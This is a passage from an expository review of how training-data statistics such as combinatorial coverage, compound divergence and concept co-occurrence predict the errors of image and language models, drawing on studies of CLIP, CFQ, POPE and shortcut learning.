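At every angle, the classifier did much worse on images with a missing pair. At 45 degrees, it correctly classified 49% of the 8,317 images without a missing pair and 18% of the 1,683 images with one. A team with limited time could reasonably test the images with missing pairs first.

But missing pairs explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. The classifier got 99% of upright digits right, so its accuracy on covered images also fell by half at 45 degrees. About three quarters of its errors at that angle were on covered images. Rotation makes digits harder to recognise in ways these four factors don't capture.

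The last two columns support the method less well. A forecaster would want to use the share of deployment pairs missing from training, but it barely changes. It is 0.07 at 15 degrees, where accuracy is 95%, and 0.07 at 75 degrees, where accuracy is 20%. The share of training pairs missing from deployment does rise steadily as accuracy falls, but it isn't a good warning sign in general. A farm with only cows would lack every training pair that involves a camel, and the classifier would still be accurate there.

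The results also depended on which factors were used to describe the images. In early experiments without a factor that responds to rotation, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes the amount of ink and doesn't change whether a digit has a loop. Someone had to know that rotation was the likely problem and add a factor for it. The digit itself was also a factor, so checking an image for missing pairs requires its correct label, which incoming data usually lacks.

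The share of deployment *inputs* with a missing pair seems a better number to report than the share of pairs that are missing, because it takes account of how often each gap comes up and is just as easy to compute. In another experiment, they trained one classifier on digits at 15 degrees and another on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both at 30, 45 and 60. The share of missing pairs was nearly the same for both (0.078 and 0.070), but 1,337 of the 30,000 test images had a missing pair for the first classifier and only 232 for the second. The second was also more accurate overall (about 85% against 73%), though it had the advantage of more training images and had already seen digits at 30 degrees.

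### Whether coverage tracks errors

In 2019, Li and colleagues argued that coverage could mislead people who test neural networks. They said that most possible combinations of values are artificial and would only be produced by an attacker, and that coverage did not correlate with the number of errors in their initial experiments with natural inputs. Cody and colleagues replied that the set-difference version of coverage avoids the first problem because it compares two sets of natural data, and that their results on rotated digits refute the second claim.

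The reply is only partly convincing. Li and colleagues criticised coverage of the neurons inside a network, which is a different measure from coverage of the inputs. The correlation in the reply also rests on a handful of angles, and anything that grows with rotation would correlate with accuracy across them. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary of the NIST and Virginia Tech work, mentions a case in which the measure could have predicted how well a model transferred to new data. That is encouraging, but forecasting the result in advance would have been harder than explaining it afterwards.

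Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, acknowledge that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the dataset. They trained three kinds of classifier on each of six public datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. For each classifier, they compared the coverage of the test examples it got right with the coverage of those it got wrong. Coverage differed between the two groups in nearly every case, which they interpret as evidence that it can anticipate errors.

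The sizes of the two groups may be a simpler explanation for the difference. The measure was again the share of training pairs missing from the test examples, and a small group of examples will lack more of those pairs than a large group. Most classifiers get fewer examples wrong than right, so we would expect the misclassified examples to lack more pairs even if coverage had nothing to do with errors. Consistent with this, the difference grew with the classifier's accuracy and was close to zero only for a classifier with 48% accuracy, for which the two groups were about the same size.

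Cody and Freeman also replaced the original factors with ones that an algorithm had learned for separating the classes. This widened the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and narrowed it in three, all on a rice dataset. *Leveraging Combinatorial Coverage in the Machine Learning Product Lifecycle* (Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues, 2024) proposes uses for coverage at every stage of a model's lifecycle. For forecasting, the evidence supports the narrower use of finding inputs worth testing.

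### Compound divergence

A model may fail on new data because the data contains unfamiliar parts or because it combines familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) separates these causes by keeping each part as common in the test data as in the training data and changing only how the parts combine. It calls the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. In the cow and camel data, the atoms are the animals and the grounds, and "cow on grass" is a compound.

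If compound *k* makes up a share p of the training data and a share q of the test data, the compound divergence is:

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9

The sum runs over all compounds. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when training and testing have no compounds in common. Here is an example with three:

| Compound | Share of training | Share of deployment | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 0.268 |
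| B | 50% | 25% | 0.268 |
| C | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The terms add up to 0.54, so D is 0.46. Because the exponent on the training share is small, D depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it does. If C made up 1% of training, with A and B at 49.5% each, D would be only 0.13.

Atom divergence uses the same formula with both exponents at 0.5, and Keysers and colleagues kept it at or below about 0.02 in their main experiments. In the cow and camel data, if deployment has half of each animal on each ground, then cows, camels, grass and sand are all exactly as common as in training. The atom divergence is therefore 0, while the compound divergence is 0.13. Even at this seemingly small compound divergence, a model that relies on the ground would drop from 99% accuracy to 50%, so the divergence cannot replace an estimate of the error.

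To test the measure, Keysers and colleagues generated CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions such as "Which costume designer of [E.T.] married [Mannequin]'s cinematographer?" The task is to translate each question into a database query. Because a program built every question from 443 rules, the researchers knew exactly which atoms and compounds each question contained. Another program divided the questions into training and test sets with whatever divergence the researchers chose.

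With a random split, three language systems of the time, including a Transformer (the design behind today's language models), all got more than 95% of the test questions right. At the highest divergence reached, about 0.7, all three averaged below 20%, even though they had trained on about 96,000 questions containing all the atoms in the test questions. Across the splits, compound divergence explained most of the variation in accuracy, with an R² of 0.81 to 0.88. Differences in the length of the questions and queries, a known difficulty for such systems, explained much less, with an R² of 0.11 to 0.22. In one of the hardest splits, the most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

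An R² that high is rare in this field, but it comes from a favourable setting. The questions are artificial, every atom is known, and a program controlled the differences between training and testing. In a real deployment, the atoms change along with their combinations.

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *\*-CFQ*, tested whether more data would solve the problem. They generated up to 41 times as many questions and trained Transformers on between about 10,000 and nearly 900,000 of them. Even with the largest training sets, the error rate at a divergence of 0.2 was about ten times the rate at 0. However, more data kept helping at high divergence even after the gains on random splits had levelled off at around 100,000 to 300,000 questions. They kept model size and training length fixed, so larger models may gain more from extra data than these did.

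### When a missing combination does no harm

A model can handle a combination it has never seen if the rest of its training data is varied enough. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small Transformers on sentences in which phrases like "on a mat" appeared in objects ("Mary saw a cat on a mat") but never in subjects. On test sentences with such phrases in the subject, the models got 1.7% right. They then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, such as ones with adjectives, relative clauses and plurals, but still no subjects with phrases like "on a mat". Accuracy rose to about 70%, and to 92% when they also added two invented kinds of phrase.

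Compound divergence also has this problem, because combinations that occur only in training raise it by reducing the share of all the others. If half the training data consisted of such extras and the other half matched deployment perfectly, the divergence would be 0.07 instead of 0. In a second dataset, made of simple commands, Moisio and colleagues found that adding variety raised both divergence and accuracy, the opposite of the pattern in CFQ. They conclude that the measure is too vague to use as a general test. A sensible response is to check whether a high divergence comes from combinations found only in deployment, which are a warning, or from those found only in training, which may well help.

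Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) report a similar result for images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Their models got better at unseen combinations when trained on a wider range of combinations, but not when trained on more pictures of the same ones. They also found that many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent even in LAION-400M. So the list of missing pairs will be very long for any broad use of an image model, but CLIP gets many of them right.

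A combination missing from the training data may still have the same effect as one that is present. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models to apply chains of simple operations, such as sorting or keeping only the vowels, to strings of letters. Models trained only on the final answers scored close to zero when none of the unseen chains had the same effect as a training chain, and roughly 80% when all of them did. The open model Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern when predicting the output of computer programs. A forecaster who counts every unseen combination as a risk will therefore raise false alarms.

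Pruthi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily as operations moved to positions in the chain where they had been rare in training. Changing which operations were adjacent had a weaker effect. For text and code, it may therefore be worth recording a concept's position as a separate factor.

### Newer language models

The CFQ results from 2019 and 2020 are out of date. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same three high-divergence splits. The models averaged 79% to 84%, depending on the training method, while the original systems averaged less than 20%.

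The divergence still doesn't predict which split is hard. It is almost identical for the three splits (between 0.69 and 0.71), but Llama with ordinary fine-tuning got 91% on one and 75% and 77% on the others. The newer models' pretraining also covered an enormous amount of text, possibly including CFQ itself, which has been public for years, so many of the "new" compounds were probably not new to them.

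This makes it difficult to repeat the experiment on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, whose training data is secret. There seems to be no published test that relates compound divergence to their errors. The closest substitutes measure something else:

- *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) treats the worked examples in the prompt as if they were the training data. Mistral Large scored 83% when the test questions used only combinations from those examples, and 76% when they used new ones.
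- *CDR-Bench* (2026) compares single text-processing operations with combinations of them. On tasks about personal information, GPT-5.5 averaged 72% on single operations and 52% on the combined task. But a combined task can go wrong at any of its parts, so some drop is likely even for familiar combinations.
- *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) avoids the need for a training set by having models write a program that reproduces the rules behind a dataset.

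Current models evidently still do worse on combinations than on single steps. It is an open question whether the hard combinations are the ones missing from their training data.

### Estimating the inputs before launch

Both measures need deployment data, which doesn't exist before launch. The best substitute is usually a log from a pilot, in which a small group of people use the system for a few weeks. A team can label a sample of the log and count the concept combinations in it, as it did for the training data. *DeepSample* (2024) addresses the related task of choosing which unlabelled operational inputs to label so that a small sample gives a good estimate of accuracy.

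A pilot deployment can miss rare combinations of concepts. If a combination appears in none of 1,000 independently sampled inputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that receives a million inputs a day would receive the combination about 3,000 times a day. A pilot run only in summer will also miss combinations that involve snow, however many inputs it logs.

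Experts can fill in some of these gaps, since a farmer knows that cows sometimes get onto the beach. They are probably better at naming combinations than at estimating how common each one is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to make the estimates manageable, with automatic trains as the main example. Experts first list everything that can occur, such as types of track, signals and weather. They then estimate how common each thing is on its own and describe the main dependencies, for instance that skiers are unlikely in hot, dry regions. An algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations from this, so experts don't have to fill in a table with thousands of entries.

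Such a model can also generate synthetic scenarios, including ones that no pilot recorded. They don't all have to be realistic to be useful. Tsarkov and colleagues skipped a step that had removed many implausible questions from CFQ, and their systems behaved much as they had on the more plausible questions. Synthetic images can reproduce the coupling they are supposed to break, because an image generator trained on web photographs may put cows on grass unless the prompt specifies another background.

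A test set that covers every pair of values is useful for finding failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they will happen. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that such sets make all values about equally common, whatever their real frequency, and that the distortion grows when the sets must cover every combination of three or four values.

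### When the estimate is wrong

Wiesbrock describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers measured the accuracy for each animal correctly, but their test sets had the wrong mix of cats and dogs. Anyone who knows the real mix can correct both reports without running the model again.

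A forecast should therefore separate how often the model fails on a combination of concepts from how common that combination will be in deployment. If that frequency is uncertain, the forecaster can give the overall error for a low and a high estimate of it.

Reweighting fails if the groups are too broad. Suppose a third of the dogs in the test set are black, and the classifier recognises 65% of black dogs and 95% of the others, or 85% overall. In a city where two thirds of the dogs are black, it would recognise only 75% of dogs, and a tester who had recorded just "dog" could not have predicted the drop. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. Nobody can do this completely, but the couplings in the training data suggest where to divide first.

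Leaving something out of the estimate does more harm, because the result then looks better than it should. In the example with 20 pairs, if the team forgets that the cameras also run at night, the list shrinks to 16 pairs. Only "cow on sand" is then missing from training, and the measure falls from 0.15 to 0.06. The forecast contains no failure rate for camels at night, so the team has nothing to reweight when the first real logs arrive. It will learn about the problem from users unless it also checks incoming inputs for unfamiliar combinations.

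## How well co-occurrence has predicted errors in image and language models

Counting rare and missing combinations is useful only if the counts predict a model's errors. Two studies from 2025 tested this on CLIP, and their results seem to conflict. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained so that the output for a picture is similar to the output for its own caption and different from the outputs for other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for every possible label, such as "a photo of a broom", and picks the closest match.

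Qu and Xie concluded in July 2025 that CLIP is worse at recognising a familiar object when it appears with objects it rarely accompanied in the training data. Five months earlier, Wiedemer and colleagues had concluded that CLIP handles combinations missing from its training data about as well as those included in it, as long as each object appears there often enough. If the earlier finding held for every task, a forecaster could count how often each object appears and ignore how often pairs appear together.

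### Familiar objects in unusual company

Qu and Xie's main test used 200,000 generated pictures, each pairing an ImageNet object, which CLIP had to name, with an "accessory" that is not an ImageNet object. For each pair, a language model wrote a one-sentence caption containing both words, and the image generator Flux.1-dev drew the scene. CLIP labelled a low-PMI picture of a nautilus shell on a corral fence "night snake", but it correctly labelled a banana on a breakfast table.

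The correlation of 0.97 and the 14-point gap between the top and bottom 5% of pictures come from the PMI of that one pair. When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI over every pair of concepts in the caption, the correlation rose to 0.99 and the gap to 18 points, so the rest of the scene seems to matter too.

Some of the pairs never occur together in LAION-400M, so Qu and Xie added a small constant to the counts to keep the PMI finite. Among these pairs, the ones made up of the most common words get the lowest scores, which makes it less likely that CLIP failed on the low-PMI pictures just because the objects were unfamiliar.

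The image generator is a bigger worry. It also learned from a limited set of pictures, so it may draw odd combinations badly, and if CLIP fails to recognize a shell, the cause may be the drawing. Qu and Xie found the pictures realistic but list this problem as a limitation. In their other experiment, they pasted a small picture of an accessory at a random position on real photographs from ImageNet, covering at most a tenth of each image. The correlation with PMI was 0.75, and the gap was 10 points. This experiment avoids most of the problem because the main object is real and a pasted object with low PMI covers no more of it than one with high PMI. The edited photographs are therefore better evidence than the generated pictures, although the correlation and the gap are smaller.

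Qu and Xie compared four versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M and found that the gap on the generated pictures was only slightly smaller in the largest model (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points).

Training on edited photographs cut the gap from 10 points to 1 on edited photographs that the model had not seen, but on the generated pictures it helped barely more than the same training with unedited photographs. CLIP may simply have learned to ignore small cut-outs. In *Worse Together*, a later version of the paper, Qu and Xie describe training on a broad range of PMI values as a promising strategy. A developer would want to test such a fix on pictures made differently from the training pictures before relying on it.

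### What a correlation of 0.97 says about one picture

We can't use PMI to tell which pictures CLIP will get wrong, even though the correlation is 0.97. Each pair has one picture, which CLIP gets either right or wrong. These outcomes could only correlate with PMI at 0.97 if nearly all the errors were at one end of the PMI scale, and the gap of 14 points rules that out. Qu and Xie don't state how they formed the points in their plots, but they must have grouped pictures with similar PMI and correlated each group's average accuracy with PMI.

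It is possible to estimate the correlation for single pictures. Qu and Xie also give the gap as 30% in relative terms, which would fit a fall in accuracy from about 47% to 33%. If PMI follows a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom 5% are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. Expected accuracy then varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 14 / 4.1, or about 3.4 points. The outcomes themselves, which are all 0% or 100%, have a standard deviation of about 49 points. The correlation for single pictures is therefore roughly

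r ≈ 3.4 / 49 ≈ 0.07

and PMI would account for about half a percent of the variation. With accuracies of 47% and 33%, the best guess for any picture in either group is that CLIP gets it wrong, so knowing the PMI would not change a single guess.

The forecast is still useful for large numbers of pictures. We would expect about 530 errors in 1,000 high-PMI pictures and about 670 in 1,000 low-PMI pictures. A developer could check this with a few hundred pictures from each group.

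Averaging also makes correlations hard to compare between studies, because averaging over bigger groups removes more random variation and raises the correlation. The correlations of 0.97 for generated pictures and 0.75 for edited photographs may partly reflect how many pictures were averaged into each point. The gap in accuracy is easier to interpret, so a forecast should state the gap instead of a correlation.

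### From CLIP to a model that answers questions

LLaVA passes the output of CLIP's image network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA that uses a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and compared it with the public version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. For each question, they averaged the PMI over all pairs of concepts in the question and the correct answer.

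| Test | Version of CLIP | Correlation | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about text in pictures | LAION-400M | 0.70 | 15 points |
| Questions about text in pictures | OpenAI | 0.76 | 10 points |
| Open-ended questions | LAION-400M | 0.62 | 15 points |
| Open-ended questions | OpenAI | 0.73 | 13 points |
| Yes/no questions | LAION-400M | 0.80 | 4 points |

Qu and Xie interpret this gap as CLIP's weakness carrying over to the larger system, but guessing could explain part of it. "Banana" and "yellow" often occur together, so a question about the colour of a banana has a high PMI, and a language model can answer it without the picture. Rerunning the questions without the pictures would show how much of the gap comes from guessing. Pasting or erasing objects would be a cleaner test of whether CLIP's weakness carries over, because the experimenter controls what is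 in the picture.

### Single objects and never-seen combinations

Before either study of combinations, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *No “Zero-Shot” Without Exponential Data* that accuracy depends strongly on the frequency of single concepts. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets and tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples of a concept brought the same improvement, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 100,000 to a million.

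Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy was still related to concept frequency after they removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million, though accuracy fell a lot overall. They removed these examples because common concepts also have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could have explained the relationship. The relationship also held for models trained entirely on generated pictures and captions.

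They then collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 rarest concepts across the training sets, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to narrow for more capable models. Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that, like Qu and Xie, they plotted averages over groups, so their results support predictions about a concept but not about a particular photograph of it.

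Concept frequencies in the four training sets used for CLIP correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.97. So when a model's training data isn't public, a public dataset should give a fair idea of which single concepts are rare in the private data.

Wiedemer and colleagues built on this to study combinations of objects. Using two standard collections of captioned photographs, they tested whether models could find the right photograph for a caption and the right caption for a photograph. A model succeeded if the correct item was among its ten best matches. A test example counted as novel if the training data contained each of its objects but never all of them together.

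By this definition, fewer than half of the examples were novel when the models searched for photographs, but nearly all were when they searched for captions. Background objects cause the difference. For example, a photograph of a man, a hat, a tractor, a fence and a dog is novel unless some training example has all five in both the picture and the caption, and few people would write such a caption. A typical test caption mentions fewer objects, so a match is easier to find.

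CLIP did about equally well on novel and known combinations when searching for photographs. It did slightly worse on novel ones when searching for captions, but still well. To predict success, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the object frequencies:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Here fᵢ is the number of training examples that contain object i. The formula is based on a simple search engine that finds all pictures with the first object and then keeps those that also have the second. Its chance of success is the product of its chances of recognising each object, so weak recognition of either makes success unlikely.

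For example, if one object occurs in a million training examples and another in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. Making either object ten times as common multiplies the geometric mean by about 3.2, but this takes nine million more examples of the common object and only 900 more of the rare one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur in training data.

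Retrieval success rose steadily with the logarithm of this mean, for both novel and known combinations, and levelled off only for the best models as they approached a perfect score. Wiedemer and colleagues improved on the other two studies by fitting their curves to individual examples instead of averages. Every fit was statistically significant at the 1% level, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Significance doesn't measure how often the formula would be right about individual examples, however.

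### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models trained on LAION-400M, so the training data can't be the whole explanation. They differ in several other ways:

| | Qu and Xie | Wiedemer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a label for one object | Match a caption with a photograph |
| Pictures | Generated or edited | Ordinary photographs |
| Other objects in the picture | Not part of the answer | Extra clues |
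| Measure of rarity | PMI of a pair | Whether all the objects ever occur together |
| Source of the counts | Captions | Captions confirmed by an image tagger |

The most important difference is probably the task. If CLIP barely recognises the tractor in "a man in a hat driving a tractor", it can still find the right photograph from the man and the hat, and the photograph only has to be among the ten best matches. In Qu and Xie's test, CLIP has to name the nautilus, and the fence doesn't help it do that. A recognition error that causes a wrong classification may therefore have little effect on a search.

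A strange accessory might also interfere with CLIP's recognition of the main object, or a fitting one might help CLIP identify it. For example, carrots next to a pie make "pot pie" a more likely label even if CLIP detects little of the pie itself. Either effect would produce a gap between high and low PMI, and comparing each edited photograph with its original would help to separate them. The second explanation fits work that Ye, Wang and colleagues presented in 2026, which describes CLIP inferring what an object is from its usual background. If this explanation is right, low PMI causes errors largely because a helpful cue is missing.

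Labelling noise could hide an effect in Wiedemer and colleagues' results. Their counts miss objects that captions leave out, so some "novel" combinations are probably in the training pictures. This would make novel and known examples look more alike than they are. Udandarao and colleagues measured a related problem and found that the picture and caption had no concept in common in 36% of training examples in one dataset, but only 5% in LAION-400M. Wiedemer and colleagues found the same pattern with both datasets, which is some evidence against noise as the main explanation. However, the 36% and 5% figures don't include captions that mention one object in the picture but leave out others.

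Random noise in the captions is an unlikely explanation for Qu and Xie's result, because it would normally weaken a correlation, not create one.

The two measures of rarity also pick out different examples. Wiedemer and colleagues call two objects a novel pair if they never appear together in the training data, whether chance predicts thousands of co-occurrences or fewer than one, while PMI distinguishes these cases. A "novel" set of three objects may also consist of pairs that appear thousands of times in CLIP's training data, which they leave for future work.

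The combinations of objects in ordinary photographs, such as a man on a tractor, may also not be unusual enough to reveal the effect. Few people would set up a photograph of a muffin balanced on a rifle, which is one of Qu and Xie's examples.

The results seem compatible. The frequency of single objects affects accuracy on both tasks. When the model has to identify one particular object, unusual pairings also reduce accuracy, but by less. A direct test would use object frequencies and the PMI of every pair together to predict errors on the same photographs for both tasks. No published study seems to have done this. Until one does, it makes sense to forecast from single-object frequencies first, and to correct for pairs only when the model will be used to pick out or name one object among others.

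### Objects that are not in the picture

Models also mention objects that are not in the image, an error called *object hallucination*. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on photographs from COCO, a public dataset with labels for 80 types of object. LLaVA mentioned at least one absent object in 63% of its responses when asked for a brief description, and in 33% when asked for a short caption.

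They then checked which objects the models invented. In photographs with a dining table, 56–66% of the invented objects, depending on the model, were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in COCO. Picking at random from COCO's 80 object types would have given about 13%. But many of the objects found near dining tables are common everywhere. Across all the photographs, the ten most common objects in COCO accounted for 42–55% of the invented objects, so overall frequency could explain most of the pattern.

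Li and colleagues built a test called POPE to measure the errors more reliably. The test has six yes/no questions about each of 500 photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often occur with those in the photograph. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly with random absent objects, 81.4% with common ones and 74.4% with frequently co-occurring ones.

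These scores include the questions about objects that are present, which dilutes the effect. The published accuracy and recall are enough to work out how often each model answered "yes" about an absent object:

| Model | Random objects | Common objects | Usual companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| LLaVA | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The fair test of coupling is the difference between a model's results for common objects and for usual companions, which is 13 points for InstructBLIP and 4 for MiniGPT-4. These differences may underestimate the effect of co-occurrence, because Li and colleagues ranked companions by raw counts, so some objects probably appear on both lists. The early LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, so co-occurrence could hardly affect its answers.

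Qu and Xie give evidence that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when concepts are coupled, but none of their questions had "no" as the correct answer, so better recognition could also explain the result. POPE includes questions about absent objects, and better recognition can't explain a rise in "yes" answers to those. Its results therefore support Qu and Xie's view that coupling biases models towards "yes", although POPE uses co-occurrence counts from COCO instead of CLIP's training captions.

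A question can also, by itself, lead a model to report an object that isn't there. *When Prompts Override Vision* includes questions such as what colour an absent object is. A model that replies "brown" may have relied on how often tables and chairs appear together in its training data, or it may have accepted the question's assumption that the object is present. Testers should score such questions separately from plain ones about whether the object is present.

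### Where the invented objects come from

Qu and Xie trace LLaVA's errors to CLIP, but CLIP is not responsible for all of them. *NoLan* (2026) took POPE questions on which LLaVA-1.5 had reported absent objects and tested the model's CLIP component alone on the same pictures. CLIP usually detected correctly whether the object was there, and the language model had apparently overridden it. The questions were about randomly chosen objects, so the result might differ for objects that often co-occur with those in the picture.

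If it does hold for them, predicting the two kinds of error requires counting co-occurrences in different data. Recognition errors would depend on CLIP's training captions, while invented objects would depend more on the language model's training text and on the questions and answers used to teach it to discuss pictures. Li and colleagues focused on those questions and answers, many of which were built from COCO.

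*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) searched five models with different designs for the components that cause these errors, using POPE's questions about objects that often appear with those in the image. It used activation patching, which replaces one component's activity with its activity from another run to see whether the answer changes. A similar arrangement of components produced the errors in all five models, and this arrangement appears to develop during training. Suppressing those components removed up to 76% of the invented objects and lowered accuracy by at most two points. This suggests that the models often have the information they need to answer correctly.

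General associations between objects may not explain all of these errors either. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) took pictures from the models' own training data and masked certain objects. The models reported absent objects more often on pictures they had seen in training than on others. If a model reported a chair only because chairs usually accompany tables, it shouldn't matter whether it had seen the picture before. Some of the errors may instead come from the model remembering the unmasked picture. A test that erases objects from public photographs could therefore overstate the error rate on new photographs.

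POPE is still a standard test. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it together with questions about Pascal VOC, another public photo collection. But POPE draws on COCO, which dates from 2014, and current models have very likely trained on COCO's pictures.

The *ReactBench* results on erased objects show that the problem persisted in 2026. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can count the co-occurrences in those models' training data and compare them with the errors.

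### Facts that lose to a more common association

Language models can make the same mistake with facts, preferring a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) calls this co-occurrence bias. In a hypothetical example on the project page, a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. Kang and Choi tested models on a standard set of facts covering 41 types of relation, and compared the models' answers with counts of how often each subject and object occur together. The models were poor at recalling facts whose subject and object rarely occur together.

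The choice of statistic can reverse the forecast here. Suppose that "Canada" appears in 100,000 of a million documents, "Toronto" in 20,000 and "Ottawa" in 5,000:

| | Toronto | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that also mention Canada | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected by chance | 2,000 | 500 |
| PMI | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Share of Canada's documents that mention it | 8% | 3% |

These made-up numbers illustrate the problem. PMI is higher for the correct answer because Ottawa is the rarer word. Conditional probability is higher for the wrong answer, the one Kang and Choi's hypothesis predicts. As with invented objects, conditional probability seems better for predicting which wrong answer will come up.

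Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), suggest why models learn facts this way. They found that a language model trained further on a few texts about a new fact tends to learn which words go together instead of the fact itself. Similarly, when Kang and Choi tried to correct the bias with extra training, it helped models memorise the rare facts it included but not recall other rare facts. Qu and Xie's improvement with edited photographs also didn't extend to pictures made in another way.

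The popularity of the competing fact also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe how dominant knowledge can obscure less prominent knowledge while a model writes, even when the training data is accurate. They report that the rate of factual errors rises linearly with the logarithm of the popularity of the knowledge involved. This mirrors the result of Udandarao and colleagues for single concepts. More text about Toronto should make a model more accurate about Toronto, but might also make it more likely to answer Toronto when the correct answer is Ottawa. A forecaster should therefore count both the texts that support the correct answer and those that support the main competing answer.

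The simple frequency of a topic in the training data also predicts a good deal about language models' errors. Udandarao and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal and colleagues (2023), as related evidence from question answering. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references, using an automated system to check them. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and how common the topic was in the training data. These two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within individual families.

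Without counting any pairs, a developer could use a curve like this to estimate how much less reliable a model's references will be on an obscure topic, or how much a larger model would help. The curve alone would not be enough to predict which false reference the model will give, because the developer would also need to know which authors, titles and journals usually appear together in the training data.

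## Judging which couplings a particular model has learned

Two models trained on the same data can fail on different inputs. A strong coupling may even have no effect. For example, neither of the models that Ravuru and Srivastava tested relied on the "always" and "never" pattern in MNLI. A forecaster therefore has to estimate what a particular model learned, as well as count co-occurrences in its data. Before training, the forecaster can partly estimate this from how easy each concept is to detect and how many counterexamples the data contains. After training, anyone with access to the model's internals can look for the couplings more directly.

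### How easy each concept is to extract

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, an early language model from Google. After training on MNLI, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. About 90% of the MNLI pairs with this kind of overlap are labeled "entailment", but the other 10% are counterexamples. BERT also had the information to avoid the error, since a separate classifier could work out who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with over 90% accuracy.

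Their explanation was that a model tends to use whichever feature is easier to extract, even if it is less reliable. They measured ease of extraction with *minimum description length* (MDL). A classifier predicts whether a feature is present in each example, and after each block of examples it retrains on all the answers so far. Each prediction adds −log₂ of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer, so a 50/50 guess adds 1 bit and a correct prediction made with 99% confidence adds about 0.014 bits. The MDL is the total, which is low for features that the classifier learns quickly.

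The first test used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2, while the true rule varied. When the rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples (sequences with a 2 that broke the rule). When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, which had an MDL about a thousand times the shortcut's, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

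Next they fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 datasets with different shortcuts. In one, the grammatical sentences began with words like "often". For each dataset they recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. The easier the true rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the true rule was easier to extract, T5 learned it even if the shortcut was present in exactly the same examples. Extractability can therefore distinguish two features whose co-occurrence counts are identical.

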